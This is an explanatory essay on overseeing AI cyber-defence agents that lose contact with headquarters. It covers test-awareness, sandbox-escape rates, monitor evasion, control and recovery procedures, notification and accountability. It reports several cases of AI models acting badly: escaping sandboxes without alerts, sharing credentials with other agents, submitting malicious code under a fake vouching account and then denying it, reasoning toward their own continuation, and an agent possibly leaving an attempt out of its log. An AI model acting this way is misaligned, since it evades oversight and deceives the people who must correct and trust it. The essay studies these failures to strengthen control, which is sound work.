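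A clean record is worth less if the agent behaves well because it thinks someone is testing it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that let people monitor AI systems had weakened. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of these properties weakened faster than they had expected. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a report on AISI's findings by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

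An agent can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it. Still, if the base's agent considered it in 96% of 300 trials, the thought would be absent from only 12. A commander who assumed the worst, that suspicion explains all the good behaviour, could rely only on those 12 trials. Even if all 12 passed without a violation, the agent's true violation rate could be as high as 22%.

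That is probably too pessimistic, because an agent so prone to suspicion may also suspect that a real operation is a test. Suspicion also doesn't always make a model more careful. In the 2026 incidents, Mythos 5 did more harm because it treated real systems as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran AISI's July test in simulation and found that the model often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models.

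Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning describes everything as simulated. The base's testers should therefore count every violation in full, whatever the agent believed, and give less weight to a run without violations if the agent suspected a test.

Anthropic's results from November 2026 are encouraging but have the same weakness. The company tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most tasks could only be completed by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). At that rate, an agent would cross its boundary about six times in 200 comparable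 scenarios. Outputs from Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted counterpart, Fable 5.2, also mentioned a suspected evaluation more often than those from other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes the two models' behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's test, recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases but rarely misused what they found. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports serious misuse in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios for the four recent models and 25.8% for Mythos 5. The recent models mentioned that they might be in a test in 43% to 67% of scenarios, and the researchers don't know whether suspicion or training made them more careful.

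Clubic reports that models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when the researchers described it to them and gave them six rules, including one to stop and report if a task needed access they didn't have. A tool for reporting security gaps also helped, even without those rules. The base's agent should have both, and its reports should go to the administrator on the base when headquarters is out of reach.

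The commander can reduce the problem of suspicion in two ways. One is to hold unannounced drills on the live network, such as having someone unplug the satellite modem on an ordinary Tuesday while the administrator stands by. The agent may still suspect a drill, but it has no more reason to than it would during a real attack.

Testers can also test the enforcing program separately, by connecting it to an agent told to exceed its limits and seeing which prohibited actions the program fails to block. The program applies the same rules whether or not anyone is testing it, so 300 trials of the program without a violation are more convincing than the same result from the agent.

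### Who does the testing

All this needs trained people, and the Pentagon is short of them. *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, reported that the Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February. GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one project each, and the projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

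Six of the ten officials told the auditors their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations, KJZZ reported. Four said no requirements for their project matched the department's tenets for responsible AI, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Findings from ten projects can't be generalized to all 378. Some of the ten were also at an early stage, which may be why three officials didn't know whether monitoring would continue after deployment.

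The Pentagon office that oversees responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and officials told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April. The council where parts of the department compare experience didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed to address the staffing and define the council's duties, but KJZZ reports that it had done neither by 22 October.

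The services carry out most of this work themselves, so testing can continue while posts at the centre are empty. But the vacancies make the base commander less likely to hear that another unit's agent failed the same trial.

Army Cyber Command has the beginnings of a test regime. It trains its agents to standards comparable to those for people in the same work roles, and each agent must get "Job Qualification Readiness" approval before its first mission, according to TechRadar's *The US Army is training AI agents to work alongside human forces*. If an agent makes an error, staff correct its approach, train it further and return it to work. Eubank, the command's head, said the Army had not "turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf".

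Qualifying agents by role makes sense because it ties the evidence to a particular job. But an agent's earlier clean trials are weak evidence of how it will behave after retraining, so the count of clean trials, n, should restart at zero for the most important tests. The Army has not said publicly whether qualification tests include a loss of contact. Its approval board could require the five tests before releasing any task from supervision.

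### Taking back control

When the link returns, the agent shouldn't simply carry on as before. Headquarters doesn't know what the agent has done, the agent has no updates on what has changed, and the enemy may have restored the link in order to use it.

The full return procedure is too slow to run after every brief fault. On the base, it should apply after nine missed signals, when the alarm wakes the administrator. The clustered losses assumed earlier would trigger it by accident about once a week, which would at least give everyone regular practice. The procedure should also apply when shorter gaps add up to an hour in a day. Otherwise an enemy could jam the link for eight minutes at a time and never trigger a review.

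People first authenticate both sides. Headquarters has to prove its identity, and the base has to prove that its agent, model and limits are the versions the commander approved. Each side should sign a fresh random number chosen by the other, so that an enemy can't replay an old exchange. Since an intruder may have stolen the signing keys from the base's computers, the duty officer and the administrator should also exchange codes from printed cards kept in a safe.

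The administrator then freezes new actions with the stop switch and clears the program's queue, because a returning link may deliver hours of outdated approvals at once. If the intruder is still active, the administrator can add defences by hand during the freeze.

Next, people compare the agent's record with logs the agent can't alter, such as those kept by the enforcing program and the network equipment. The most worrying mismatch is an action that appears in the equipment's logs but not in the agent's record, because it may mean the agent or someone else bypassed the enforcing program. An action that appears only in the agent's record may have failed, or the agent may have invented it.

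This comparison can miss activity if people start with an incomplete list of records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company missed the January break-in at first because its search of about 141,000 transcripts left out a set that had also had internet access. Its wider search first scanned for signs such as public internet addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts this flagged. The base should likewise start from a complete list of its machines and connections, instead of searching the records someone expects to be relevant.

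Logs of actions can also miss things. In another AISI experiment, researchers had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked only their actions. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts it did make succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网科技 reported. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. An administrator should therefore examine the machines as well as the logs, looking for new accounts, changed files and unfamiliar programs.

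After that, people account for every copy of the agent and every credential. Counting copies isn't enough if one agent has given its access to another. In AISI's July test, a Mythos 5 agent published the password for one of its accounts so that other agents could use it, iTnews reports. Replacing every credential the agent could have used is safer than trying to work out which ones it exposed, and it also cuts off any copy that people missed.

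Someone then has to check whether the original order still holds. The officer who gave it, or a successor, should confirm the purpose, the permitted targets and the rules of engagement as if giving the order for the first time.

Finally, a named person accepts, amends or ends the delegation in writing. If nobody signs within a set time, the delegation ends. The agent can provide information for this decision, but it shouldn't recommend its own renewal, since the models in the 2026 incidents tended to reason towards whatever let them continue. Accepting the delegation for the future doesn't approve what the agent did while out of contact. Officials should judge each of those actions by the limits that applied when the agent took it.

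In an offensive operation, the agent may have deleted itself, in which case headquarters can't query it and has to rely on what it can observe from outside. Headquarters should treat the agent as still running until someone confirms it has stopped or the last lease has expired.

### Telling the people affected

An agent that was out of contact may have harmed people who don't know it, as Claude did in the 2026 incidents. Anthropic has since notified everyone affected. The base might need to tell a contractor whose laptop the agent isolated or an allied unit that lost a shared service. The notice should give the time, the systems affected, what people need to undo and whom to call. The base should send it as soon as it knows someone is at risk, without waiting for an investigation that may take weeks.

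People may also need to be told if anything the agent said to them was false. In AISI's test, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and used a second fake account to vouch for it. iTnews reports that when someone else pointed out that the code was malicious, the agent denied wrongdoing and then replaced the code with a new version. A human should therefore write the notice, after checking every message the agent sent outside the base.

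Secrecy makes this harder in offensive operations. A commander can't easily tell a foreign hospital that an American agent passed through its network, and for some operations the duty to notify Congress applies instead. But if patients may be in danger, the hospital needs enough information to repair its systems, perhaps passed on by a national cyber response team that doesn't identify the source. An official who withholds a notice should record why and set a date to reconsider.

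### Who answers for what the agent did

Some philosophers think no one can fairly be blamed for what an autonomous machine does. Robert Sparrow made the best-known version of this argument in *Killer Robots* (2007), which describes a hypothetical autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its designers may have warned that it could behave unpredictably. The commander didn't choose the target and couldn't have foreseen the choice. Punishing the aircraft would be meaningless. Sparrow argues that fighting a just war requires someone to be responsible for such deaths, so armies shouldn't use these weapons.

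The usual reply is to invoke command responsibility, under which Additional Protocol I can hold superiors responsible for a subordinate's breach if they knew about it, or had information from which they should have foreseen it, and didn't take all feasible measures to prevent or repress it. The rule doesn't quite fit an AI agent, because it assumes a subordinate who can commit a breach. But its test of what the commander knew and did is sound, and it applies even more directly to the commander's own decision to release the agent.

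A commander who releases an agent that failed the ceasefire test, or that was never tested, can fairly be blamed if the agent then attacks during a ceasefire. Nobody could have predicted which server the agent would attack, but the commander either had the test result or chose not to get it.

Another commander might have 300 clean trials, a working stop switch and limits that suit the mission. This commander still accepted a risk of up to 1% in each situation and has to explain why. But if a rare failure causes harm, punishing the commander may well be unfair, and Sparrow is right on that point. It may also be unfair to punish someone whose well-maintained brake fails, yet people still expect the owner to pay for the damage and find the cause. The state should do the same when an agent fails.

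A force might abuse this by calling every failure rare and unforeseeable. But the excuse gets weaker each time, because each failure gives the commander more reason to expect another. A commander who lets the agent resume after a failure without finding the cause is in much the same position as the one who skipped the test.

Blame can also disappear because too many people share it. Representative Don Bacon complained in 2025 that the Pentagon has "too little clarity in who is responsible for what", according to Military Times. The documents for the base's agent can assign most of these responsibilities in advance. The commander answers for the limits, the testers for reporting results honestly, the duty officer for each renewal, the supplier for any defect it knew about and hid, and the watchkeeper only for following the instructions on the card beside the switch.

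### The night on the remote base

The administrator reconstructs this log in the morning from several records.

| Time | What happened | Whose record shows it |
|---|---|---|
| 01:50 | The duty officer at headquarters renews the lease | Headquarters |
| 02:10 | The agent isolates the maintenance laptop and asks to isolate the scheduling server | Agent and enforcing program |
| 02:11 | The last signal from headquarters arrives | Satellite modem |
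| 02:12 | The duty officer approves the request, but the message doesn't get through | Headquarters |
| 02:14 | After three missed signals, the agent stops waiting for an answer | Agent |
| 02:17 | The agent blocks traffic from a second laptop to the scheduling server | Agent, enforcing program and network equipment |
| 02:20 | After nine missed signals, the alarm wakes the administrator | Alarm |
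| 02:26 | The agent tries to isolate the server without approval, and the program refuses | Enforcing program only |
| 02:38 | The administrator sees someone using a stolen password on the server and, with no flights due that night, isolates it by hand | Administrator |
| 04:40 | The link returns and delivers the old approval, which the program rejects as expired | Enforcing program |
| 04:46 | The duty officer and the administrator authenticate each other with signed messages and printed codes | Both |
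| 04:48 | The administrator turns the switch to freeze new actions | Enforcing program |
| 05:10 | The administrator compares the records and finds the 02:26 request missing from the agent's | Administrator |
| 05:25 | The administrator finds the agent and two helpers, all on the agent's own server, and replaces every credential they could have used | Administrator |
| 05:35 | Headquarters reports a new medical flight at 07:00, so the server must stay connected | Headquarters |
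| 05:45 | The administrator cancels the stolen password, checks the server and reconnects it | Administrator |
| 05:55 | The commander amends the delegation so that the agent may only watch, copy logs and warn people | Commander |
| 06:15 | The administrator tells the contractor who owns the maintenance laptop | Administrator |

Headquarters had approved the request. The program was still right to refuse the agent at 02:26, because nobody on the base could have known about the approval, and headquarters could just as easily have said no. Waiting gave the intruder 12 more minutes on the server before the administrator isolated it.

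The missing entry worries the commander more than the refused request. The agent's logging may have failed briefly, or the agent may have left out an attempt that would count against it. Until testers can tell which, the commander keeps the agent's powers reduced and has the administrator defend the network by hand.
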